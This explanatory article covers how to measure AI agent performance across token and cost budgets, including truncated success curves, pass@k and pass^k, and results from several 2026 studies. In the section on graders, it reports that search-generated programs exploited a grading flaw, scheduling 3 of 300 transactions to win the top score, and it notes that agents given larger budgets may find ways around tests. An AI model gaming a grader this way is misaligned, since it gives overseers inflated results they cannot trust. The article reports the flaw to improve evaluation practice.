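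This calculation truncates long runs. It is sound as long as the agent doesn't know about the stopping rule, because the rule then has no effect before the run is stopped. An agent that knew about the rule might behave differently.

Lin and colleagues tested forecasting, not behaviour under a stated limit. An agent that forecasts poorly is unlikely to pace itself carefully, but it can still submit its work when a counter shows that its budget is nearly gone. Training can also improve forecasting. Fine-tuning raised a small model's accuracy from 25.5% to about 90% at judging whether a puzzle was still feasible, though its estimates of the budget needed remained much less reliable. If developers train agents to use budget information, a truncated curve that correctly predicts one version's success rate under a smaller budget may be wrong for the next version.

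### When more time changes the score

Short and long runs can differ even when the agent doesn't respond to its budget. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) reports separate runs of 5, 10 and 20 minutes on four scientific tasks. In one task, the agent had to estimate the redshift of 20 galaxies, which is how much the expansion of the universe has stretched their light, and could use a specialist model supplied with the task. The score is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

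| Information given to the agent | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | −0.43 | −0.44 | −0.71 |
| Also the name of the right model | −0.51 | −0.52 | −0.52 |
| Also how to load and call it | −0.61 | −0.56 | −0.38 |
| Also a full recipe | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

More time lowered the average score of agents that had only the task description and raised it for agents that also knew how to call the model. Agents given the full recipe had no room to improve. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that an agent with too little information uses the extra time to go further with a wrong approach.

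The agents probably didn't know their deadline, since the published system prompt mentions no time limit, but all of this could have happened without their knowing it. Part of the change may come from the scoring, which leaves out unfinished runs, whereas a success curve includes them. So a slow, poor run counts in the 20-minute average but not in the 5-minute one.

Wiedmann and colleagues checked this by keeping only the agent configurations that had produced a scored run at all three time limits. On the redshift task, the average score still fell, from −0.44 to −0.77. The check reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because slow runs of the same configuration can still enter the average at a longer time limit. For their smallest model, with three tasks pooled, a fall in the average disappeared once they required at least three scored runs per time limit.

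The fall with little information also seems specific to the redshift task. On a scale where 0 is the language model alone and 1 is the specialist model, extra time changed the average across the three tasks by −0.002 with only the task description (95% interval −0.036 to 0.031, which includes zero). With instructions for calling the specialist model, extra time raised the average by 0.045 (interval 0.018 to 0.078).

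### Applying a smaller cap afterwards

Wang, Wang and Nie (2026), in *TESTEVO-BENCH*, used long runs to calculate success rates at smaller budgets. Their agents wrote or updated tests for Java programs after a code change. A newly written test counts as a success if it passes on the new code and fails on the old. Each run had a budget of $3, and the software stopped it after the first model call that pushed its total cost above that amount. Wang and colleagues then rescored the same runs at $1 and $0.50, counting every run whose total cost exceeded the smaller cap as a failure.

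The results below for writing new tests give the share of individual tests that succeeded, so they differ from the benchmark's main scores, which average over tasks.

| Agent program and model | $3 | $1 | $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.6% | 44.2% | 21.6% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 69.8% | 59.3% |
| SWE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.5% | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| SWE-Agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.5% | 59.1% | 49.4% |

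The published prompts don't include a budget, so the agents probably had no information about the 3-dollar limit. If so, the first dollar of each run is a fair sample of what the agent would do under an unannounced 1-dollar cap. The recount still doesn't give the success rate under such a cap, because it uses each run's final cost instead of its cost to target. An agent that has written correct tests after 60 cents may spend another 60 cents checking them. The recount treats this run as a failure at 1 dollar, although stopping it there would have left the correct tests in the file.

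Runs that end abnormally can leave usable work. When SWE-Agent with Opus updated existing tests, its log recorded an unsuccessful exit in 40.3% of runs. In the main results for the same agent, only 11.0% of runs had no test or had an edit that the evaluator could not apply. Many of the runs that exited unsuccessfully must therefore have left something to grade.

The recount therefore gives a lower limit on the success rate under a cap the agents aren't told about. If the agents never spoil tests that are already correct, a smaller budget can't produce more successes, so the result at $3 is an upper limit. At $1, Gemini CLI's success rate would then be between 69.8% and 71.3%, which is precise enough for most purposes. The ranges are much wider for Claude Code (44.2% to 70.6%) and SWE-Agent with Opus (18.8% to 59.5%).

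Grading the files as they stood when each run passed 1 dollar would close these gaps, if the evaluator had saved them. METR points out that intermediate measurements are difficult when checking a result takes a lot of resources. Here the check would be fairly quick, since running all the tests for the 746 tasks once takes about an hour, while an agent needs about 39 hours of machine time to write them.

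A 1-dollar cap excluded few of Gemini CLI's runs because they cost 33 cents on average, compared with 88 cents for Claude Code. Wang and colleagues call the two agents that use Gemini more robust to tight budgets, but the recount is no evidence that Gemini would do better than Opus with a budget that was tight for both. The average cost of Claude Code's remaining runs falls to 57 cents at the 1-dollar cap, but only because the cap excludes the expensive runs.

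The figures are directly useful to a buyer who discards any job that costs more than a dollar, but they don't predict what Claude Code would do if its prompt set a one-dollar budget. It might check its work less and finish most jobs within budget, or it might ignore the limit, as Ramp's agents did.

### Checking the curve with short runs

An evaluator can test this for a given agent by running a sample at the smaller cap and comparing the results with the truncated curve. In the example, the new runs would be capped at 2 million tokens and use the same task and version of the agent. If the user will tell the agent its budget, the prompt in these runs should state it too. Mixing new long runs with the short ones, instead of relying on old records, keeps a change in the model or its servers from being mistaken for an effect of the cap.

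Suppose that five of ten short runs succeed, compared with three of the ten long runs by 2 million tokens. If all the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 10 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 10) ≈ 0.21

The observed difference of 20 percentage points is about as large as the standard error, so it could easily be chance. With 100 runs of each kind and the same success rates, the standard error would be about 7 points, and the difference would be hard to attribute to chance. Smaller differences require far more runs. For a difference like the one between 10.3% and 12.8% in the search experiment to be twice its standard error, the evaluator would need about 1,300 runs of each kind. The short runs account for less of the token use, since 100 of them use at most 200 million tokens, while 100 long runs can use a billion.

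The evaluator should compare the two curves at every budget up to 2 million. An agent that knows about the cap might submit simple solutions sooner but abandon difficult ones, so the curves could differ at smaller budgets and still meet at 2 million. A second set of short runs, in which the agent isn't told about the cap, would separate the effect of telling it from any effect of the software. If these runs also differ from the truncated curve by more than chance would explain, some setting in the software probably depends on the cap.

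The records that Wiedmann and colleagues released would allow such a comparison without new runs, because they include 720 time-stamped runs per task at each time limit in the main experiment. One could compare the share of all 20-minute runs that submitted a good enough answer within the first 5 minutes with the share of 5-minute runs that succeeded. If the agents were unaware of the limit, the two shares should differ only by chance.

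Agreement at one budget doesn't guarantee agreement at a much smaller one. An agent that works normally with 5 million tokens might change its plan completely with 500,000. The short runs should therefore include the smallest budget for which the evaluator plans to report results.

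## What do measured curves show that a single success rate hides?

Measured success curves differ most in whether they are still rising when the evaluation stops. McFadyen and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gave agents far larger budgets than evaluators usually allow, so the curves continue past the point where an ordinary test ends. The main experiment used six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All six worked on five benchmarks with the same simple agent program. When a conversation exceeded 130,000 tokens, the program replaced the older part with a summary so the run could continue for millions of tokens.

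Each model made ten runs per task, five with correctness feedback (the agent learned whether each submission was right) and five without. Token caps ranged from 5 million on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects, to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's earlier data from two cyber tests, which had five runs per task, all with feedback. In one, ten models attempted 71 short hacking challenges with a cap of 50 million tokens. In the other, five models had a cap of up to 100 million tokens to attempt The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack that Folkerts and colleagues described in March 2026.

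### Gains beyond the usual budget

McFadyen and colleagues compared success rates at the cap with success rates at the budget that published evaluations typically allow for each of the five main benchmarks. Where published budgets differed, they used the largest. The gains below are averages over the six models, and the ± figures probably show the spread between models. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

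| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

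McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising token budgets above the usual level improves success rates little on the two software benchmarks. For TerminalBench, this is mostly because the comparison starts at 7.3 million tokens and ends at 10 million, an increase of only 37%. Per tenfold increase in tokens, the success rate rises almost as much as it does on FrontierMath.

The starting point of 7.3 million tokens is also high for most TerminalBench tasks, because it corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. The shortest limit, 10 minutes, corresponds to about 0.9 million tokens, so the budget for a typical task is probably much closer to 1 million than to 7 million. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* used a starting point of 1 million tokens and reported that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about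 25% by 10 million. A reader who saw only that result would get a very different impression of TerminalBench from one who saw only the figure of 1.3 points.

### Is the curve still rising at the cap?

McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of a curve by comparing the success rate at the cap with the rate at half the cap:

slope at the cap = (F(cap) − F(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

A rise of 3 points over the last doubling of tokens is a slope of about 10 points per tenfold increase, since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.30. They treat a curve as flat if its slope is below 1 point per tenfold increase.

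In the ten-run example, the success rate is 40% at 5 million tokens and 50% at 10 million, so the slope is 33 points per tenfold increase in tokens. The entire rise comes from run E, which succeeds at 7 million, and the curve is flat from there to the cap. One or two runs can also have a large effect on the slope in real data. On SWE-Bench Pro, each model made 500 runs with feedback and 500 without, and two successes between 15 and 30 million tokens are enough to lift either curve above the threshold. FrontierMath had only twelve problems and 60 runs per curve, so a single late success produces a slope of 5.5 points per tenfold increase.

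By this measure, all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the hacking challenges were still improving at the cap. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while the newer models generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, only Opus 4.6 was still improving without feedback, and only Opus 4.6 and Opus 4 were with it. HealthBench scores were flat for every model from 16,000 tokens on. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. Opus 4.5 was still improving only without feedback and Opus 4.6 only with it, which could easily happen if two runs in 500 decide the result.

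A flat curve can also have opposite causes. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve levelled off because the model could get no further, while Claude Mythos Preview's levelled off after it had completed most of the attack. The other three models' curves were still rising at the cap. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI expects performance on its simulated attacks to improve with budgets above 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

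Sometimes a curve is flat because few runs are still going. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, 68.7% of runs succeeded, 31.0% ended under the rule against repeated answers, and 0.3% reached the cap. A higher cap could therefore add at most 0.3 points to the average unless the evaluator also changed the stopping rule. On FrontierMath with feedback, the last tenfold increase in budget added 11.9 points, but the next could add at most 5 because only 5.0% of runs reached the cap. On TerminalBench, the limit is 13.2 points. Evaluators should report both the slope just before the cap and the share of runs still going there, since the slope shows recent growth and the share limits how much more is possible.

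### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can have a higher success rate because it solves new tasks, solves the old ones more consistently, or needs fewer tokens and so finishes more runs within the budget. McFadyen and colleagues measure these changes separately. *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. For the tasks within a model's reach, *efficiency* is the number of output tokens it needs to solve a task, and *reliability* is the share of runs that succeed.

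They fitted a regression for each benchmark to estimate how these quantities change with release date and task difficulty. The table shows the estimated difference between the oldest and the newest model on a task of average difficulty, calculated from the regression coefficients. "No clear change" means the estimate was not statistically significant.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Output tokens per solution | Reliability (points) |
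|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | +49 | −75% | +22 |
| FrontierMath | +63 | no clear change | +61 |
| TerminalBench | +25 | −33% | +15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | no clear change | +22 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | −19% | +10 |
| HealthBench | +10 | −49% | no clear change |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and efficiency on four. Greater reach helps users who can check every answer and try again, even if most runs fail, but users who have to use the first result need reliability.

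Reach and reliability are not fully separate, because a higher chance of success per run also makes a model more likely to solve a task at least twice. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each run has an 8% chance of at least two successes in five runs. With a 30% chance per run, it has a 47% chance. Part of the measured growth in reach may therefore come from tasks that the older models could already solve occasionally.

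The efficiency figures compare different sets of tasks because newer models solve more of the hard ones. McFadyen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the tasks every model had solved. On the hacking challenges, 27 of the 71 tasks remained, and the saving fell from 75% to 60%. On FrontierMath, only four problems remained, too few for an estimate.

The FrontierMath results are also the least certain because the twelve problems are public, so the newer models may have seen them in training. All the main results depend on one simple agent program, so McFadyen and colleagues regard their curves as a conservative estimate of what larger budgets can achieve. A flat curve such as HealthBench's might rise with a different program.

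### Tokens allowed and tokens used

A success curve cannot fall as the budget grows, but success often falls when plotted against the tokens agents actually used. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, plots many combinations of model and agent program this way. Its trend line rises at first, then flattens or declines at high token use, and the paper concludes that longer runs do not reliably lead to more solutions.

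The ten runs would produce a similar plot. The five successful runs used 3.2 million tokens on average, and the five failures used 7.2 million. Agents tend to use more tokens when a task is going badly, but raising the token cap never reduced the number of successes.

*APEX-Accounting* (2026) tested agents on accounting tasks with caps of 1, 5, 10 and 50 dollars per task, and the prompts gave the equivalent number of tokens. Raising the cap raised the scores, but under any one cap, a model scored lower on the tasks where it used more tokens, because harder tasks took more tokens and still went worse. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within groups is the opposite of the relationship between them. The low caps most hurt models with expensive tokens, including Claude Fable 5, because each dollar bought fewer tokens. At the 50-dollar cap, models used an average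 of only 64.7% of their budget, so a higher cap would probably have affected a minority of tasks.

Raising a model's reasoning setting is also easy to confuse with giving it a larger budget. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark. The setting changes how the model works from the first step, so this result doesn't mean those agents would have done as well with a smaller budget. The models, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini, are also several generations old.

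### Curves that cross

Language models can swap ranks as the budget grows, as Hoos and Stützle's two algorithms did. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports such reversals on reasoning questions and describes a benchmark as having a separate ranking for each token budget. Some reversals occurred because the limit cut answers off midway, as on the mathematics test MATH-500 at 4,096 tokens, but others remained after the researchers controlled for this. On other tests, a larger budget doesn't make up for a weaker agent. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work, with roughly a tenth of the tokens that the DeepSeek models used.

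*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM Research, 2026) shows that rankings can also depend on the number of runs. The paper studies evolutionary search, in which a language model proposes programs, an evaluator scores them, and the better ones become starting points for new proposals. In the paper, a "seed" is one independent run, and an iteration is one proposal within it. Papers in this field usually report one run, sometimes up to three, for a fixed number of iterations.

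Oved and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to test three search strategies, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five optimisation tasks. Each strategy made 40 runs of 200 iterations per task, or 8,000 proposals. From these runs, they calculated the expected result of every smaller budget. For 5 runs of 100 iterations, for example, they took each run's best score in its first 100 iterations, found the highest score in each possible group of five runs, and averaged these highest scores. This assumes that a run's first 100 iterations don't depend on how many are planned. An evaluator who cuts an agent's recorded run short afterwards relies on the same assumption.

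The Cloudcast task is to plan the cheapest way to send data to several destinations. The scores below are in thousandths, and higher is better.

| Strategy | Expected best score with 1 run | Best score with 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 (first) | 1.59 (second) |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 (second) | 1.52 (third) |
| EvoX | 1.19 (third) | 1.82 (first) |

EvoX is the worst choice with a budget of 1 run and the best with a budget of 40, because its typical run is poor but at least one was much better than anything the other strategies found. The leader also changed between these budgets on one of the two mathematics tasks, from AdaEvolve to EvoX. It stayed the same on the other mathematics task and on PRISM.

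The right-hand column is much less stable than the left-hand column, which averages over all 40 runs. There is only one way to choose 40 runs out of 40, so each right-hand number is the score of a single program, the best that the strategy found. If EvoX's 1.82 came from a lucky run, another 40 runs might put AdaEvolve first.

Oved and colleagues also estimate how often a smaller budget gives a different ranking from the full one. For each strategy, they draw 40 runs at random, with replacement, from the 40 recorded. They then rank the strategies using only part of the budget (say, 5 of these runs) and again using all of it. The probability of rank reversal is the share of 2,000 such draws in which the two rankings differ. It fell steadily as the number of runs in the smaller budget grew. When they kept all the runs but shortened them, the ranking settled only near the full 200 iterations.

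This probability is always zero at the full budget, because the two rankings are the same there. It therefore shows how well a small experiment predicts the result of this particular large one, but not whether repeating the large one would give the same order. Since a random draw leaves out any given run 36% of the time, a better test of EvoX's lead on Cloudcast would be to count how often it still came first across random draws at the full budget. The measure also counts every change of order equally, even between two strategies that are almost tied.

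Near-ties also affect the paper's advice on how to divide a budget. Given 800 proposals on PRISM, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. But going from 1 full-length run to 40 raised EvoX's score only from 26.254 to 26.256, so it hardly matters how many full-length runs EvoX makes.

### When the higher score is not a better solution

The most dramatic gain from extra runs in Oved and colleagues' experiment came from a flaw in the grader. In the transaction-scheduling task, a program has to order 100 database transactions in each of three workloads so that they finish as early as possible. The grader checked that the submitted schedule contained no repeated or invalid transactions, but not that it included all 100, so a program could produce a schedule that finished sooner by leaving some out.

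| Strategy | Expected best score with 1 run | Best score with 40 runs | Transactions scheduled by the best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 4,766 | 21,277 | 3 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,229 | 4,973 | about 255 of 300 |
| EvoX | 4,255 | 4,386 | 300 of 300 |

With 40 runs, the ranking is the reverse of what a user would want. AdaEvolve's winning program schedules one transaction per workload and skips the other 99. EvoX ranks last, although its winning program is the only one that schedules all 100.

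Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this trick, so a single run had a 5% chance of finding it, and three runs a 15% chance. Oved and colleagues see this as a reason for more runs, because a small experiment would probably have missed the flaw. But the extra runs only produced the strangely high score, and someone still had to read the program to find out what caused it.

The flaw also affects the single-run column. If both of these runs scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged roughly 3,900, below the averages of both other strategies. In that case, AdaEvolve's apparent lead with one run comes entirely from two programs that skip 99% of the work. A success curve has the same weakness, since it counts whatever the grader accepts. A late rise may mean that agents with more tokens found a way around the test, so some of the solutions that appear only at large budgets are worth reading.

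### When is one number enough?

A single success rate is a good summary if the curve flattens early and the evaluator's budget is beyond that point. HealthBench is such a case under McFadyen and colleagues' protocol. But the evaluator can only know whether this holds after measuring the curve at least once, and a new model's curve may differ from those of older models.

Cost is the most obvious reason to use a single modest budget. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI and the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports an average cost of about $10 per run with a cap of 50 million tokens. At that price, five runs on each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550 per model. Some of Irregular's harder challenges cost close to $100 per run. The benefit of a larger budget can be small, since success on AISI's tasks rose by about the same amount with each doubling of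 the budget, so each gain required twice as many extra tokens as the last. However, about 8% of the tasks could be solved only with 10 to 50 million tokens.

Total token use grows more slowly than the cap because many runs end before reaching it, whether or not they succeed. In the ten-run example, raising the cap from 2 million to 10 million tokens per run increases total use from 19 million to 52 million, which is less than three times as much under a cap five times as high.

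The other arguments for a fixed budget are that it makes results comparable and avoids saturation, the point at which agents solve nearly everything and the test can no longer distinguish them. AISI gives both reasons for its cap of 2.5 million tokens when tracking progress on hacking tasks, but acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. It tracks the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds with a given probability, here 80%. AISI says that without the cap, success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon.

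A larger cap doesn't have to make new results incomparable with old ones. If the agent doesn't know its budget, a run of 50 million tokens also shows what it had achieved after 2.5 million, so an evaluator can continue an old series and add the rest of the curve. Saturation is a more serious problem, but the low cap already fails to prevent it. With only 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks in every run, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six in every run. A still lower cap would separate the models again, but mainly by how few tokens they need. Longer tasks would be a better solution, though they take more work to build.

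AISI's July post argues for reporting whole curves, because a score from a curve that is still rising is only a lower bound. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Testing every model with the same small budget can therefore underestimate how fast models are improving. At the frontier, the larger budget raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because the longest task in the suite, as AISI described it in May, took 12 hours.

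The difference arises partly because a low cap cuts off long tasks first. Across 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI found that if a task would take a skilled person ten times as long, the fewest tokens any agent needed were about five to ten times as many, with considerable variation. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

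Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, similarly argues that single-number benchmarks obscure trends relevant to safety. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, he proposes evaluating models by their performance at different amounts of computation. For a safety assessment, this is hard to dispute when the curve is still rising, because an attacker with a large budget is not bound by the evaluator's cap.

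Several summaries reduce the curve to a single number for a table or a decision. The values below are for the ten runs.

| Summary | Value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate at a fixed budget | 40% at 5 million tokens | depends on the chosen budget |
| Success rate at the plateau | 50%, if the stretch from 7 to 10 million counts as one | undefined if the curve keeps rising |
| Budget needed for a fixed success rate | 7 million tokens for 50% | undefined if the agent never gets there |
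| Gain per tenfold increase in budget | 40 points, from 1 to 10 million tokens | assumes a roughly steady rise |
| Value of successes minus cost | depends on prices | requires a value for each success |

The user can calculate the last row after assigning a dollar value to a success. Suppose a million tokens cost 1 dollar. If a success is worth 10 dollars, the best cap among those where the curve rises is 2 million tokens, at which ten runs cost 19 dollars and produce 30 dollars of value. If a success is worth 50 dollars, the best cap is 7 million tokens, at which ten runs cost 43 dollars and produce 250 dollars of value.

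Other summaries compare the agent with a person. The time horizon does this indirectly, through the length of the tasks. A more direct comparison finds the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person given the same amount of money. This uses the whole of both curves, but it gives no finite answer if the agent is ahead at every budget, and small errors can change the answer a lot if the curves are nearly parallel.

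AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. This figure is high when the cap is too low for most runs to succeed, and it rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. In the ten-run example, it is 10 million tokens with a cap of 1 million, 6.3 million with a cap of 2 million and 10.4 million with a cap of 10 million. The 2 million cap has the lowest cost per success, but its success rate is only 30%. That cap makes sense for a buyer who can start another run, but an evaluator who used it would miss two of the five successes. For its own tests, AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising. This check requires some runs with a cap above the budget being assessed.

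## How should success over several attempts be counted?

A buyer who can rerun an agent after a failure needs to know more than its single-run success rate. Two measures describe success over several attempts. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. When k = 1, both equal the single-run success rate.

The usual estimate of pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The evaluator makes n runs on a task, where n is at least k, counts the c successes, and considers every possible group of k runs:

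pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs that all failed, so the fraction is the share of groups of k runs without a success. At the full cap of 10 million tokens, five of the ten runs succeeded and five failed. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 10 consist of two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 10/45 = 0.778.

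A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, uses the observed success rate p and gives 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. The result is lower because the formula in effect assumes that each run is put back before the next is drawn, so the same run can be drawn twice. This happens in one pair out of ten, and such a pair contains a success only half of the time because the repeated run adds no second chance. The other nine pairs in ten consist of two different runs and contain a success with probability 0.778, so the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.778 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.75.

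The lower figure would be correct if the agent's true chance of success, p, were known to be 0.5, but the evaluator knows only the results of ten runs. If many evaluators each ran an agent with p = 0.5 ten times, some would count three successes and others seven. Estimates from pairs of different runs would average the true pass@2 of 0.75, because any two different runs both fail with probability (1 − p)². Estimates from the simpler formula, which squares the observed failure rate, would average only 0.725. The average of that square exceeds the square of the true failure rate by the variance of the observed rate, which is p(1 − p)/n, or 0.025 here.

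The error can be much larger when successes are rare and k is large. If an agent has a 10% chance of success per run, its pass@10 is 65%, but the simpler formula applied to sets of ten runs gives 49% on average. Chen and colleagues point out that an unbiased estimate allows a fair comparison between experiments with different numbers of runs, although it can vary slightly more from one experiment to the next.

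Counting groups works for pass^k too:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

| k | pass@k | Simpler formula | pass^k | Simpler formula (p^k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.778 | 0.750 | 0.222 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.917 | 0.875 | 0.083 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.969 | 0.004 | 0.031 |

When k is 6 or more, the estimate of pass@k is exactly 1, because any six of the ten runs include a success. Even so, an agent with a 50% chance of success per run fails six times in a row 1.6% of the time. Estimates with k close to n depend on very few runs, and at k = n a single success changes the estimate from 0 to 1.

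### Occasional and dependable success

Both measures apply to one task at a time, and the evaluator then averages them over tasks. Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, made three runs per task on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified with two models whose weights are public. These are the results when the agents could use an ordinary command line:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@3 | pass^2 | pass^3 |
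|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56.7% | 62.7% | 65.4% | 50.7% | 47.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.7% | 64.7% | 68.8% | 48.7% | 44.8% |

If every task had a 56.7% chance of success, pass@3 would be 92% and pass^3 would be 18%. The measured values are much closer together because each model solves many tasks almost every time and others almost never. Calculating these metrics from an average success rate therefore greatly overestimates pass@3 and greatly underestimates pass^3.

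The two models have the same success rate, but GPT-OSS solves 17 more tasks in at least one of three runs (pass@3) and 13 fewer in all three (pass^3). It therefore suits users who can test and retry more than users who can't. These differences in task counts are small enough that another three runs might change them.

*SEATauBench* (2026), a customer-service test in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by pass@1 to separate consistency from the overall success rate. With k = 3, the ratio is 0.84 for Nemotron and 0.79 for GPT-OSS, so 84% of Nemotron's successful runs were on tasks that it also solved in both other runs.

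*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for agents that talk to customers and change records in a database. Such an agent handles the same kind of request repeatedly, but each customer gets only one result. GPT-4o, then among the best models, solved fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

Newer models are more capable, but the gap remains. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 66.5% and a pass^20 of 47.5%. Qwen3.8-27B's pass@1 was about 15 points lower, at 51.7%, but its pass^20 was just 10.9%. The model solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, so on nearly four tasks in five some attempts succeeded and others failed.

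In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe pass@k as measuring an agent's capability ceiling and pass^k as measuring its reliability floor. When they deliberately made some tool calls fail, pass@3 stayed fairly stable while pass^3 fell by up to 24 points. Much of this difference could come from how the two measures are calculated. If an agent's chance of success on a task falls from 90% to 80%, pass@3 falls only from 99.9% to 99.2%, while pass^3 falls from 73% to 51%. A stable pass@3 is therefore weak evidence that the faults did little harm.

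The attempts can also come from different agents. Magnuson and colleagues compared the agent that had a command line with one that had to use a debugger, a tool that pauses a program so that the user can inspect it. In single runs, each agent seemed to solve problems that the other missed. To test this, they estimated the chance that at least one of two runs succeeds when each agent makes one:

1 − (n − c₁)(n − c₂) / n²

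Here c₁ and c₂ are the two agents' successes in n runs each. Since the two runs come from separate sets, they cannot be the same run. Together, one run of each agent solved 60.3% of the problems with Nemotron and 60.0% with GPT-OSS. Two runs of the command-line agent solved more, 62.7% and 64.7%. Most of the apparent difference in what the agents could solve was ordinary variation between runs.

### Unit tests are not attempts

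The formula for pass@k gives a number for any n and c, even if they don't count attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake in which an evaluator uses the number of unit tests (small automatic checks of a program) as n and the number that pass as c. In the paper's example, one agent's program passes 4 of 10 tests and another agent's program passes 2 of 5. With k = 5, the formula gives 0.976 for the first and 1.000 for the second.

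Both programs fail 60% of their tests, so each agent has made one attempt at its task and failed. The tests all examine the same program, and passing one of them doesn't make up for failing another. The score also depends on how many tests the task happens to have.

Jiang, Zheng and colleagues say this mistake is current practice, but they demonstrate it with synthetic results in their own benchmark. Their finding that it inflates scores by 0.85 to 0.97 therefore gives little idea of the error in published rankings. In a small trial with real tasks, Claude Code made one attempt at each of five SWE-bench Verified problems. Its solutions passed an average of 80% of the hidden tests, but it fully solved only one problem.

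The corrected measure, reliability@k, is pass@k with real attempts. The name is confusing because an agent that succeeds once in five tries can score well on reliability@5, although few users would call it reliable.

### Several submissions within one run

An agent can make several submissions within a run, and it can also make several fresh runs. Fresh runs can each get a full budget or share a single budget. The usual pass@k describes fresh runs with a full budget each. Ten such runs can use ten times as many tokens as one, so a high pass@10 doesn't by itself show that retrying is a good use of tokens.

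The formula does not fit submissions within a run, because the agent can learn from its earlier answers. McFadyen and colleagues measured the benefit of resubmission directly, by subtracting the share of runs whose first submission was correct from the share with at least one correct submission. For HealthBench, they counted an answer as correct if it scored at least 0.38, the median.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain (without / with feedback) |
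|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 / 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 / 3 |

Correctness feedback clearly raised the share of runs that eventually succeeded on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On the other three benchmarks, the effect was not statistically significant. Feedback matters most on Humanity's Last Exam, where an agent can quickly propose another answer once it knows the last one was wrong. McFadyen and colleagues left out the multiple-choice questions because an agent with feedback could work through the options.

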